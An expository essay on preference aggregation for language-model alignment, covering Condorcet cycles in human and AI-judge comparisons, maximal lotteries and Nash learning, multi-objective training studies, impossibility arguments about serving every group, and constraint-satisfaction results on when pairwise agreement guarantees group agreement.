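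Adding one more dimension can bring cycles back even when everyone has a simple ideal point. Suppose three villages at the corners of a triangle share a bus stop. Wherever the stop is, two of the villages can always move it closer to both of them. Richard McKelvey proved in 1979 that this instability is usually extreme, with chains of majority votes leading almost anywhere. A language model's reply can vary in length, caution, friendliness and much else, so a single dimension is unlikely to capture everybody's preferences about it.

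### How often do cycles happen in elections?

Political elections seem to have very few cycles. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (2025) covers 253 electoral polls from 59 countries and reports no robust evidence of a cycle in any of them. *BallotRank* (2026) reports a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in a majority vote, in 536 of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States and in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) cites a review of 37 earlier studies, which concluded that the paradox was possible but probably not widespread. Van Deemen (2014), however, considered the matter unsettled in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox*.

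Condorcet winners are less common in data from outside politics. *BallotRank* also covers 22,309 polls from a free online voting service, and only 74% of them had a Condorcet winner. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports a Condorcet winner in 86% of all the elections it covers, but in only 37% of those that ranked cities. In another 28% of the city rankings, some city was unbeaten but tied with at least one other. In the remaining 35%, every city lost to some other city, so there must have been a cycle.

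The number of options probably matters a lot. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* describes a simulation in which 15 voters had preferences based on distance, as in many models of politics. There was a Condorcet winner 98% of the time with three options but only 59% with 50. National elections usually have few serious candidates, and voters often see them as lying between left and right. Such elections are close to the single-peaked case, so their good record may not carry over to choices with many options and no obvious order.

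### Cycles in the data that train language models

Language models can produce an enormous number of replies to the same prompt. In a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two replies at a time and choose the better one. A reward model learns to give each reply a score that fits these choices, and the language model is then trained to produce high-scoring replies more often.

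Scores can't match a cycle of preferences, because A can't score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if there are no ties, some set of scores agrees with every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. It is enough to check for cycles of three, because the options in any longer cycle include three that form a cycle themselves. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If A beats C, then A, C and D form a cycle, and if C beats A, then A, B and C do.

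Three replies can be ranked in six ways. If every way of dividing people among those six rankings is equally likely, Liu and colleagues estimate that about 6% of the divisions produce a cycle. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) gives the exact figure for a large population as 1/16. As the number of replies grows, the chance of a cycle somewhere among them approaches 100% exponentially fast, at least if annotators choose their rankings independently and at random. Liu and colleagues prove that this also holds when some replies are more popular than others, provided the differences stay within fixed limits.

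Many possible replies are plainly bad, and a cycle among them hardly matters to a developer looking for the best one. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three replies form a cycle but a fourth beats them all. In their model, however, such a winner becomes unlikely as replies are added. With three annotators, its probability falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of replies. Whether real replies behave like this depends on how many are about equally good.

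Recent measurements mostly concern AI judges, which developers often use instead of human annotators. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested three of them on long answers to questions. GPT-4o's choices formed a cycle in 4.7% of the testable triples, Llama 4's in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5's in 15.3%. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports a 2% rate for GPT-4o's labels on another dataset.

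Averages like these can hide how unevenly cycles occur. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), several AI judges compared the outputs of eight systems on each of 30 documents. Depending on the judge, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples formed cycles, but 33% to 50% of documents had at least one. On the worst document, 30% of one judge's triples formed cycles, more than the 25% expected if a coin toss decided each comparison. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo's choices were generally less consistent when the models it compared were closer in quality. Many cycles may therefore involve replies that are nearly as good as each other, where choosing the wrong one matters little.

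A single judge's preferences can form a cycle even without disagreement between people. Such cycles could be noise, but Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found that noise around one ranking could not explain the choices of seven open models. In one task, the models chose which of two people a runaway car should kill. One model tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete. The inconsistencies remained when the prompt wording and option order were fixed.

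Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may behave like a group of voters, drawing on a different consistent ranking each time. A mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better than a single one did. On the car dilemmas, one ranking best described Gemma 4 31B's choices, while DeepSeek-R1 14B's required nearly five, though tests on artificial data showed that the method was less reliable with that many. The rankings may reflect different guesses rather than competing values. More than four were needed to explain Qwen 2.5 14B's answers about which isotope has the longer half-life, a question with a correct answer.

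Cycles can also appear when performance measures, such as accuracy, running time and output length, are treated as voters that rank language models. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) does this and reports at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. However, the search covered every set of three among six measures and every set of three models with complete data, so it had many chances to find a cycle in each subject.

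None of these figures measures how often majorities of human annotators form cycles. Some developers remove evidence of cycles before training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a process that corrects comparisons, or gives them less weight, when they form cycles that contradict a trusted reward model. This removes mistakes but could also remove real disagreement. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) tests a method for learning cycles on artificial ones, built from three replies that each beat another on a different criterion, such as honesty or helpfulness. Success on that test shows that a method can represent cycles, but it does not show that ordinary data contains many.

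### What to do with a cycle

Standard reward training still produces an answer when preferences form a cycle, but the answer can be arbitrary. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, training ranks replies by a version of the Borda count, in which a reply's score depends on how often people prefer it to a randomly drawn competitor.

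Suppose people prefer reply A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one. If all three replies appear equally often as competitors, they get equal scores. But if B appears half of the time and the others a quarter each, A wins 54% of its comparisons, B 50% and C 46% (counting a comparison with itself as half a win). A scores highest only because B, the reply it beats, is more common in the data. Strong training on these scores would make the model give reply A nearly every time. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a similar cycle to show how much the result depends on which comparisons the dataset contains.

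Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model, without using scores, to produce replies that people would prefer to those of an opponent, usually a version of the same model. At equilibrium, the model's replies win at least half of the comparisons on average, whatever the opponent does. For a single prompt with a fixed list of replies, and no penalty for moving away from the original model, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery, a voting method from the 1960s that chooses among options at random. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends this method for training language models.

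In the balanced cycle, the lottery gives each reply a probability of one third. In an uneven cycle of three, each reply's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. Suppose A beats B by 80% to 20%, B beats C by 60% to 40%, and C beats A by 60% to 40%. The lottery then chooses A 20% of the time, B 20%, and C 60%. C gets the highest probability because only B beats it, and B loses heavily to A.

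Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium is a single reply if and only if that reply is a Condorcet winner. Otherwise, the equilibrium mixes at least three replies. According to Halpern and colleagues, under a standard model of how people choose, the lottery has the best worst-case guarantee for people's total satisfaction, up to small terms, of any method that uses only anonymous comparisons.

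Winning half of the comparisons does not guarantee that everybody is satisfied. If the housemates drew one of their three programmes at random, Ana would have a one-in-three chance of getting Evening, where her loss is 0.9.

Lotteries can also change abruptly with the mix of voters. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, give an example with three AI models and two groups of users. In both groups, Model 1 beats Model 2 and Model 2 beats Model 3. Model 1 beats Model 3 among English speakers but loses to it among Spanish speakers. Every win is by 80% to 20%. If 51% of the users are English speakers, the lottery always chooses Model 1. If 49% are, it chooses Models 1 and 3 about 49.5% of the time each.

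Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose a "robust lottery", which maximizes the lowest win rate in any group. They tested it on votes from LMArena, a website where people compare AI models. With all the votes pooled, the ordinary lottery always chose Gemini 2.5 Pro, so no other model beat it and there was no cycle at the top. But this choice did much less well among users of some languages, a conflict between groups that pooling the votes had hidden. The robust lottery divided its choices among four models and did better in its worst group.

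Another approach keeps the disagreement in the reward model. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe training several reward functions so that the share of functions that score one reply above another matches the share of people who prefer it. For the balanced cycle, three functions are enough, one for each of three rankings like the housemates'. A developer can then offer several replies or, as Halpern and colleagues suggest, choose the version that best fits what a user has said they prefer. People who disagree can then each get a reply they like, but they still have to settle on a single answer for anything they share, such as a rule about which requests the system refuses.

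## What training one language model for several objectives has shown

Developers usually train a language model for several objectives by combining them into one score. The model writes a few replies to a prompt, and each reply gets a score for every objective, such as helpfulness or brevity. Suppose one reply scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for brevity, while another scores 0.6 and 0.8. With 70% of the weight on helpfulness and 30% on brevity, the first reply has the higher combined score, 0.75 to 0.66. If the weights are swapped, the second reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.55. Training makes the higher-scoring reply more likely and the other less likely, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model, and repeats this over many prompts.

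### Helpfulness and seven other qualities

For *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, David Tsoi and Esra Dönmez trained models for helpfulness and one other quality at a time. They wanted to know whether a developer can predict, before training, if one model can improve on both.

Their method, multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), learns from pairs of replies in which one is more helpful than the other. Training raises the probability of the more helpful reply relative to the other, starting from a reference model. Let d be how far it has done so, and let m be how much better the more helpful reply is on the second objective (negative if it is worse). Training tries to increase

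z = (βd − (1 − w)m) / w

where β is a constant and w is the weight on helpfulness. If the more helpful reply is also better on the second objective, z starts lower and the reply gets a stronger push. If it is worse, the push is weaker. The smaller w is, the more the second objective matters.

Before training, Tsoi and Dönmez measured the conflict rate and the correlation between each pair of objectives. The conflict rate is the share of reply pairs in which the two objectives favour different replies. To find the correlation, they had the reference model answer 400 prompts and a separate reward model score each answer on both objectives. They used two datasets: HelpSteer, scored by people, and UltraFeedback, scored by GPT-4. They trained for both more and less verbosity, so the seven pairs of objectives gave eight settings.

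| Second objective | Scored by | Correlation with helpfulness | Conflict rate | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | People | 0.98 | 3% | 5 of 5 |
| Coherence | People | 0.91 | 7% | 5 of 5 |
| Complexity | People | 0.10 | 20% | 2 of 5 |
| Longer replies | People | −0.16 | 23% | 1 of 6 |
| Shorter replies | People | 0.16 | 77% | 0 of 6 |
| Honesty | GPT-4 | 0.85 | 18% | 0 of 5 |
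| Instruction-following | GPT-4 | 0.88 | 16% | 0 of 5 |
| Truthfulness | GPT-4 | 0.81 | 19% | 0 of 5 |

The last column seems to omit gains too small to distinguish from chance. For complexity, average helpfulness rose at all five weights, but by less than 0.015 at three of them.

On the human-scored data, the measurements predicted the results well. Correctness and coherence improved together with helpfulness at every weight, while making replies shorter made them less helpful. On the data scored by GPT-4, the measurements looked nearly as favorable as they had for coherence, but no model improved on both objectives.

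Conflict between the objectives probably doesn't explain most of that failure. In a trade-off, one objective should improve as the other gets worse, but 13 of the 15 models trained on UltraFeedback got worse at helpfulness as well. The trained models also wrote much longer replies, with averages ranging from about 600 to 970 words, compared with 234 for the reference model. Most of their replies repeated phrases.

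Tsoi and Dönmez then had the same models answer again, with an option that discourages repetition. Replies became about half as long. Scores barely changed for the HelpSteer models but rose by 0.10 to 0.15 on both objectives for the UltraFeedback models. By average score, six of the eight settings now beat the reference model on both objectives at every weight. In one of the other two, shorter replies still traded off against helpfulness. In the other, truthfulness fell at every weight even though helpfulness rose.

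The new setting also changed the wording and content of the replies, and the same reward model scored them before and after the change. The replies may therefore have become better, or the reward model may just give repetitive text lower scores. Each result also comes from a single training run of an older model with 7 billion parameters.

Every pair in this study includes helpfulness, so the study gives no direct evidence about whether other qualities, such as honesty and truthfulness, are compatible with each other. HelpSteer's five qualities form ten pairs and UltraFeedback's four form six. Nine of these 16 pairs do not include helpfulness and so remain untested.

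The correlations do give a hint about some of them. If two qualities have correlations r and q with helpfulness on the same replies, their correlation with each other is at least

r × q − √((1 − r²)(1 − q²))

The lowest possible correlation between correctness and coherence is 0.81, so those two must move together on the reference model's replies. For honesty and truthfulness, the minimum is only 0.39. For complexity and verbosity, the correlation could be almost anything between −1 and 1. Two goals that both correlate highly with a third must therefore correlate with each other to some extent, whereas low compatibility costs don't carry over in this way. But truthfulness shows that a high correlation between two goals does not guarantee that both will improve together.

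### Accuracy, conciseness and clarity together

Lu and Jiang studied training with three objectives at once. In their main experiments, models solved mathematics problems from the MATH-500 set and got rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. They compared nine existing ways of combining objectives. Five combine the rewards, and four, including MGDA, combine the gradients. Across the whole study, they used nine open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

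In this study, an objective suffers interference if it falls clearly below its own peak during training while another objective improves. On three small models, 19 of 30 training runs showed interference, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. Eighteen of those 19 runs were on two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. On the newer Qwen3, most methods improved all three objectives. Larger models showed a similar split. With one of the methods, accuracy on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 fell from 0.67 to 0.51, while the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 improved on every objective.

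Training can be unstable even with one objective, so Lu and Jiang also trained the smaller Qwen2.5 for accuracy alone. Its final accuracy was 0.54, compared with 0.36 when they trained it for all three objectives with equal weights. Training for conciseness alone reduced accuracy to zero, presumably because the shortest possible reply contains no answer.

This comparison goes straight from one objective to three, so it doesn't show whether two would have been enough. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) suggests that conciseness was probably responsible. Models trained only for accuracy and only for clarity stayed similar to each other throughout training, while training for conciseness took the model in a different direction. Lu and Jiang's programming experiment shows that two objectives can be enough. As programs shrank from 73 to 19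 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the share that passed their tests fell from 57% to 42%.

The gradients of these objectives rarely conflicted, even in pairs (see the section on Pareto fronts). Lu and Jiang looked at the rewards themselves to explain how an objective can still get worse.

### The covariance law

Take one prompt, and let p(y) be the probability that the model gives reply y. Let s(y) be the reply's combined score and η a small step size. An idealized training step multiplies each probability by e^(ηs(y)) and then rescales them all so that they add up to 1. For a small step, the new probability is about

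p(y) × (1 + η(s(y) − s̄))

where s̄ is the model's average score on this prompt. Replies with above-average scores become more likely, and the rest become less likely. To find the effect on objective i, multiply each change in probability by the reply's reward rᵢ(y) and add up the results:

change in i ≈ η × the sum over y of p(y) × rᵢ(y) × (s(y) − s̄) = η × Cov(rᵢ, s)

The covariance is positive if replies with a high combined score also tend to do well on objective i. Since s is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights λⱼ, we can split it up:

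change in i ≈ η × the sum over j of λⱼ × Cov(rᵢ, rⱼ)

The term for j = i is the weight times the objective's own variance, which is never negative. So if every pair of objectives has a covariance of zero or more, no choice of nonnegative weights can harm any of them, to a first approximation. Checking pairs is then enough for a group of any size. With many prompts, the same holds for covariances averaged over the prompts.

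Two objectives with a negative covariance can still improve when trained together, but adding a third can make one of them worse. Suppose accuracy, conciseness and clarity each have a variance of 1. Accuracy has a covariance of −0.6 with each of the other two, and conciseness and clarity have a covariance of 0.5. If we train for accuracy and conciseness alone with equal weights, each changes in proportion to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so both improve. The same is true of accuracy and clarity, and conciseness and clarity also improve together because their covariance is positive. If we train for all three with equal weights, accuracy changes in proportion to 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, so it gets worse.

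The problem in this example comes from the choice of weights. If accuracy gets 1.5 times the weight of the others, all three objectives improve. But if every covariance were −0.5, no weights would improve all three, because the three rewards would add up to the same total for every reply, just as three gradients 120 degrees apart add up to zero.

The covariances depend on which replies the model currently gives, so they change during training. Suppose a model has three ways to answer a mathematics problem:

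| Reply | Accuracy | Conciseness | Probability at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rambling | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Full working | 1 | 0.6 | 10% |
| Bare answer | 0.3 | 1 | 10% |

At first, accuracy and conciseness have a covariance of about +0.07, because rambling, the main alternative, scores low on both. Once the rambling is gone and the model splits its replies equally between the other two kinds of reply, the covariance is −0.07. If conciseness has 70% of the weight, the bare answer has the highest combined score. Accuracy then rises from 0.13 to about 0.56 while the rambling disappears, and later falls towards 0.3 as bare answers replace the other replies. A developer who checked the covariance only at the start would have expected both objectives to keep improving.

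Lu and Jiang's measurements partly support the law as an account of one way objectives can interfere, but it doesn't explain the largest declines. In an experiment on following instructions, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the combined score on 42% of the training prompts, and it fell slightly while the model got better at obeying constraints. On the mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.36 even though almost no prompts had a negative covariance. In a summarization task, the share of the source that summaries covered fell from 0.24 to 0.05, again with very few negative covariances. Lu and Jiang point out that the law describes only one small training step. Real training takes larger and noisier steps, and success on the training problems need not carry over to the test problems.

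They also used the law to design a training method that raises an objective's weight when its covariance falls below a target. With the highest target they tried, final accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 0.36 to 0.44, and conciseness fell from 0.96 to 0.86. By then accuracy had 74% of the weight, which means much of the gain came from favoring accuracy over the other objectives. The method did not prevent the collapse in the summaries.

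Averages over prompts can also hide conflicts. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, describe objectives that normally fit together but clash in particular cases, such as when a security expert asks for code that looks for vulnerabilities. They wrote 91 prompts with conflicts, disagreements or missing information and gave them to four models. Only 14% of the replies fully dealt with the difficulty, for instance by asking whether the user had authorization, and another 13% partly did. The prompts are few and synthetic, so the results are weak evidence of how often such cases come up in practice.

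### Training for three objectives or three groups

Three objectives can also improve together. *FIRM* (2025) reports a model that improved from 0.48 to 0.65 on helpfulness, from 0.09 to 0.13 on harmlessness and from 0.85 to 0.99 on conciseness. However, conciseness was an undemanding objective, because its reward penalized only replies above a certain length.

*OrthAlign* (2025) comes closer to comparing pairs of objectives with larger groups. It trains a model for harmlessness, then helpfulness, then truthfulness, and reports gains over other methods with both two and three objectives. But comparing methods does not isolate how much adding the third objective worsened results on the other two.

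These objectives are qualities of a reply, and most people care about several of them. Two groups of users may both want honesty and helpfulness but still disagree about a particular answer. There seems to be no study published in 2025 or 2026 that trains one model for three or more groups of people and compares it with models trained for each pair of those groups.

Such a study would be feasible for a few groups. Three groups need seven models: one for each group, one for each pair and one for all three. The single-group models would show the best result each group could get, and the others would show how much each group loses by sharing a model. Ten groups would need 56 models, even without training any for combinations of three to nine groups. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a pooled average can hide failures that affect only one group, so the study would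 have to report each group's results separately.

### Two impossibility claims

In the absence of such experiments, some researchers have argued from theory that one model cannot serve everybody.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose an "alignment trilemma" for training on human feedback. They argue that a training procedure can have any two of three desirable properties, but not all three: representing diverse human values, requiring a feasible amount of data and computation, and being robust to manipulation and changing conditions. If they are right, the three properties form a minimal conflict set, and checking them in pairs would not reveal the conflict.

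But the three members of this set are properties of a training procedure, so the trilemma says little about conflicts between people. Sahoo and colleagues call a model representative if

|the population's average score for the model − the score estimated from training data| ≤ ε

with ε here standing for an error in the estimate. A model that delights 90% of people and horrifies the rest can pass this test, and so can a model that everyone hates, as long as the estimate is accurate. The definition would also work for a population of one. Even if the trilemma is true, it therefore leaves open whether any two or three groups have incompatible values.

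The assumptions behind it are also strong. The main lower bound grows as 2^d, where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With 50 yes-or-no features there are about 10¹⁵ possible situations, and the bound is that large only if a system can learn very little about one situation from the others. Representativeness alone requires much less data. If scores run from 0 to 1, a random sample of about 10,000 people is enough to estimate a given model's average score to within 0.01, with 95% confidence, however large the population is.

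Sahoo and colleagues also define robustness as doing well in nearly all situations drawn at random, but their argument that it is intractable concerns the worst possible situation. They state the trilemma informally, sketch the reasoning, and acknowledge that worst-case bounds may overstate the difficulty. Their practical criticism, that developers often rely on a few thousand comparisons from similar annotators, doesn't depend on the theorem.

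Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) directly study conflicts between cultural groups in *Mission Impossible*. In their basic setup, each group finds each possible action either acceptable or unacceptable in a given situation. A language model is universally aligned if everything it might do is acceptable to every group. They argue that this is impossible when groups disagree and the model has to give a substantive response.

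The paper's stated assumption of disagreement is that some action is acceptable to one group and unacceptable to another. This is too weak to prove that universal alignment is impossible. At a tolerance of 0.3, for example, Ana accepts Morning and Ben does not, but both accept Midday. The proof needs two groups with no acceptable action in common, which is already a conflict within a pair. Universal alignment would also be impossible if every pair of groups had an acceptable action in common but no action was acceptable to all of them, as with the three housemates.

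Formally, a response is substantive if at least one group finds it acceptable. A polite refusal that every group accepts would qualify, and so would a neutral summary of the different views. The theorem doesn't establish whether such a reply exists, because that depends on the actual groups.

Habib and colleagues also consider partial satisfaction, and there the size of the group matters. Suppose there is one action for each of N groups. Each group gives its own action a score of 1 and every other action a lower score b. It considers the model aligned if its average score is at least t. If the model chooses all the actions equally often, each group's average is

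b + (1 − b)/N

which falls below t when N is greater than (1 − b)/(t − b). Take b = 0.2 and t = 0.5. With two groups, each gets 0.6 and is satisfied. With three, each gets about 0.47 and nobody is. Every pair can agree on a mixture, but the three groups cannot.

No other mixture would satisfy all three groups. Each group needs the model to choose its favourite action at least (t − b)/(1 − b) = 37.5% of the time, and three such shares add up to more than 100%, as they did with the departments' budget.

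The argument makes the strong assumption that no compromise reply exists. If some reply scored 0.6 with everyone, the model could always give that one. A language model has a vast number of possible replies, and for many disagreements at least one of them is probably tolerable to everyone. For others there may be none, for example when one group wants the model to help with something that another considers gravely wrong. The argument shows what follows from such a conflict, but gives no evidence about how common these conflicts are.

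### Adjustable and separate models

One reply to these difficulties is that people who disagree can use different models instead of sharing a single compromise. The simplest approach is to train one model for each set of weights, but *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) notes that the number of training runs soon far exceeds the number of objectives. If developers allow weights in steps of 10%, three objectives give 66 combinations and ten objectives give 92,378.

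*A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025) describes a method called Rewarded Soups, which reduces the training needed by merging models. It trains one model per objective and then averages their parameters in whatever proportions a user wants, so ten objectives need only ten training runs.

Tsoi and Dönmez tested a related method on helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained models at six weightings of the two objectives, merged the two models nearest to each new weighting, and compared the result with a model trained directly at that weighting. On average, the merged models differed from the directly trained ones by 1.1 points on helpfulness and 1.2 on harmlessness. These differences are fairly small, since the six original models spanned about 11 points on helpfulness and 16 on harmlessness. Using the nearest trained model instead of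 merging did about as well on helpfulness but was off by 2.3 points on harmlessness. Neither method reliably matched direct training, and they tested only two objectives and only weightings halfway between neighbouring trained models.

Researchers can also train a single model that takes the desired weights as an input. *One Model for All* (2026) does this for three objectives and measures how well the order of the resulting scores matches what the user asked for, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The model scored 0.83 for harmlessness, 0.51 for helpfulness and 0.65 for humour, compared with 0.23, 0.34 and 0.43 for an older method. A user can therefore steer all three objectives at once, though still rather imprecisely for helpfulness.

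Such a control is most useful where the objectives conflict. Tsoi and Dönmez note that offering a choice between correctness and helpfulness would be pointless if one model can improve both. They also warn that a user could lower a harmlessness setting and get less safe replies. If those replies help someone harm other people, the choice shouldn't be left to the user alone, so somebody has to decide how far each user may lower the setting.

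Even with separate models, people still have to make some decisions together, such as the housemates' choice of a thermostat programme. For lasting disagreements, Bao and colleagues recommend personalizing the response in some cases and using participatory decision-making in others. One of their examples is a hospital official who wants a quick briefing for the board about a suspected leak of patient data. Patients, the board, compliance officers and the contractor under suspicion may want different things from that briefing, but the hospital can send only one.

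AI might still help people choose a shared answer. Halpern and colleagues mention systems that turn several models' views into a consensus statement, and others that help groups deliberate. These could find a compromise that people had overlooked, or persuade some of them to accept outcomes they had rejected. If there is still no outcome that everyone finds acceptable, at least one person will have to live with a result they find unacceptable.

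## What a check of pairs can and cannot certify

If two members of a group have no acceptable outcome in common, the whole group has none either. One failed check therefore proves that 100 stakeholders cannot all agree, whatever the other 98 want.

A group may be unable to agree even if every pair in it passes. Any group that cannot agree contains a minimal conflict set, which we can find by removing members until removing any one more would end the conflict. If every pair passes, that set must have at least three members. So passing every pair proves that the group can agree only if we separately know that no minimal conflict set has more than two members. We know this, for example, when the group must choose one temperature and each member accepts a range, or when each member sets separate limits on each issue and every combination is available.

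We can draw a pairwise check as a graph, with a dot for each stakeholder and a line between any two who can agree. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, the graph is a triangle both at a tolerance of 0.3, when they cannot agree as a group, and at 0.6, when they can. We need a list of compatible groups to tell these cases apart, since it includes the trio at 0.6 but not at 0.3.

When four stakeholders are joined by a line between every two, 17 lists of which groups can agree fit the graph. Each of the four trios may or may not be able to agree, which gives 16 possibilities. If all the trios can agree, the foursome may or may not be able to, which adds one more. With five stakeholders and a line between every two, there are more than 1,000 lists. Any of these lists can occur, since each group on the list could have its own outcome that suits its members and nobody else.

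### Four regions and three colours

Suppose a map has four regions, each bordering the other three, like a round park inside a ring of three districts. We have three colours, and six stakeholders each watch one border and insist that the regions on either side have different colours. There are 81 ways to colour the map, and each stakeholder accepts 54 of them.

No colouring satisfies all six stakeholders, because with four regions and only three colours, two regions must have the same colour, and every pair of regions shares a border. But a colouring can satisfy any five of them by giving the two regions on the remaining stakeholder's border the same colour and using the other two colours for the other two regions.

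The six stakeholders therefore form a minimal conflict set. All 56 groups of two to five members can agree, so checking every one of them would not reveal the conflict.

### Tree-like groups

Database researchers study tables that share some of their columns, and ask whether one large table could have produced them all. They have worked out exactly when a certain kind of agreement between pairs of tables is enough to guarantee that it could. Here, each table is a stakeholder's list of acceptable combinations.

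Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo are planning a party. Ana cares about the venue and the date, Ben about the date and the caterer, and Cleo about the caterer and the music. Each lists the combinations they would accept. Suppose Ana's list has exactly the same dates as Ben's, and Ben's has exactly the same caterers as Cleo's. Then we can take any combination from Ana's list, add one of Ben's with the same date, and add one of Cleo's with the same caterer to get a plan that suits all three. *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* (2020) gives this kind of chain as a case in which checking pairs is enough.

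Now suppose Cleo cares about the caterer and the venue instead, so that the three decisions form a loop:

| Person | Acceptable combinations |
|---|---|
| Ana | Hall on Saturday, or garden on Sunday |
| Ben | Saturday with the bakery, or Sunday with the grill |
| Cleo | Hall with the grill, or garden with the bakery |

Any two lists still match fully. But the hall requires Saturday, Saturday requires the bakery, and Cleo accepts the bakery only in the garden. Starting from the garden fails in the same way.

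*Structure and Complexity of Bag Consistency* (Atserias and Kolaitis, 2020) describes the general theorem, which Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis proved in 1983. Fully matching pairs guarantee a joint table exactly when the sets of columns are acyclic. Sets are acyclic if they can be ordered so that the columns each set shares with earlier sets all belong to one of those earlier sets. If the sets are cyclic, some tables with those columns match in pairs but have no joint table.

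Suppose one stakeholder cares about decisions A, B and C, a second about C, D and E, and a third about E, F and A. These three form a loop, but adding a fourth stakeholder who cares about A, C and E makes the arrangement acyclic. *Gamma Acyclicity, Annotated Relations, and Consistency Witness Functions* (2025) uses these four sets as an example. We can start with any combination on the fourth stakeholder's list and extend it with a matching one from each of the other lists. Adding a stakeholder can therefore make a check of pairs more reliable, provided the new stakeholder's list also matches everyone else's.

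Matching fully is a much stronger condition than sharing one acceptable outcome. Suppose Ana insists on Saturday, Cleo insists on the grill, and Ben's list is as in the table. Ana and Ben can agree on Saturday with the bakery, and Ben and Cleo can agree on Sunday with the grill. Ana and Cleo have no decision in common, so they cannot conflict. Yet the three cannot all agree, even though they form a simple chain.

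The solution is to carry the result of each comparison forward. Comparing Ben's list with Ana's removes his Sunday option and leaves only the bakery. Comparing what remains with Cleo's list leaves nothing, which proves the conflict. In a tree-like group of 100, this takes 99 comparisons, made from the outer members inwards. If the last list still contains a combination, everyone can agree, and we can retrace the comparisons to build the outcome.

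Atserias and Kolaitis proved that the theorem also holds when the tables record how many times each combination occurs. For example, the three friends might be planning 30 parties, and each might want fixed numbers, such as ten parties in the hall on a Saturday. But with counts, checking whether all the tables can be satisfied together is NP-complete even for a loop of three decisions, so nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time.

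### Demands closed under a majority operation

Loops are less of a problem if the demands are closed under a majority operation. Such an operation combines three values into one and returns any value that appears at least twice. *A polynomial-time algorithm for median-closed semilinear constraints* (2018) gives the median, the middle of three numbers, as an example. A demand is closed under the operation if combining any three outcomes that satisfy it, decision by decision, always gives another outcome that satisfies it.

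Suppose Ben must start his talk at least an hour after Ana starts hers. Ana and Ben could start at 9:00 and 13:00, respectively, at 10:00 and 11:00, or at 12:00 and 14:00. The median times, 10:00 for Ana and 13:00 for Ben, also meet this requirement. The same is true of any three schedules that meet it. If Ana's times are all moved an hour later, each is still no later than Ben's time in the same schedule, so their median, which also moves an hour later, is no later than his.

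If a budget covers only two of three projects, the set of plans it allows is not closed under a majority operation. The budget can fund the first and second projects, the first and third, or the second and third. Each project appears in two of these three plans, so combining the plans by majority would fund all three projects, which exceeds the budget.

If a demand is closed under a majority operation, the restrictions it places on pairs of decisions determine it completely. The budget lacks this property. Any two projects can go ahead together, so checking projects two at a time does not reveal the limit.

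These are pairs of decisions, not pairs of stakeholders, and the difference matters. Suppose Ben must start at least an hour after Ana, Cleo at least an hour after Ben, and Cleo at most an hour after Ana. Any two of these demands are compatible, but all three are not. A procedure called path consistency finds the conflict:

1. For each pair of decisions, list the combinations that the demands allow.
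2. Delete a combination if some other decision has no value that fits both parts of it.
3. Repeat until nothing changes.

With these talks, the procedure deletes every combination in which Cleo starts less than two hours after Ana, because that leaves no time for Ben. Cleo's limit of one hour rules out the rest, so the list for Ana and Cleo is empty.

*Exploring Directional Path-Consistency for Solving Constraint Networks* (2017) states that path consistency always gives the right answer when the demands are closed under a majority operation. If no list ends up empty, we can build a joint outcome one decision at a time without having to undo an earlier one.

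To see why, suppose we have settled three decisions and need a value for a fourth. Each settled decision leaves a set of values that fit it, and step 2 guarantees that every two of these sets overlap. Let u be in the sets for the first and second decisions, v in those for the first and third, and w in those for the second and third. Then u and v both fit the value we chose for the first decision, and w fits some other value of it. Combining these three pairs of values gives our chosen value for the first decision, because it appears twice, together with the combined value of u, v and w. This combined value therefore fits the first decision, and by the same argument it fits the other two. With intervals on a line, the combined value is the middle one of u, v and w. A similar argument works for more than three settled decisions.

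The map has no majority operation when there are three colours. Suppose one existed and turned red, green and blue into red. Take three colourings of two neighbouring regions: red and green, green and red, and blue and red. Each is acceptable, but combining them makes both regions red. The same problem arises if the operation returns green or blue.

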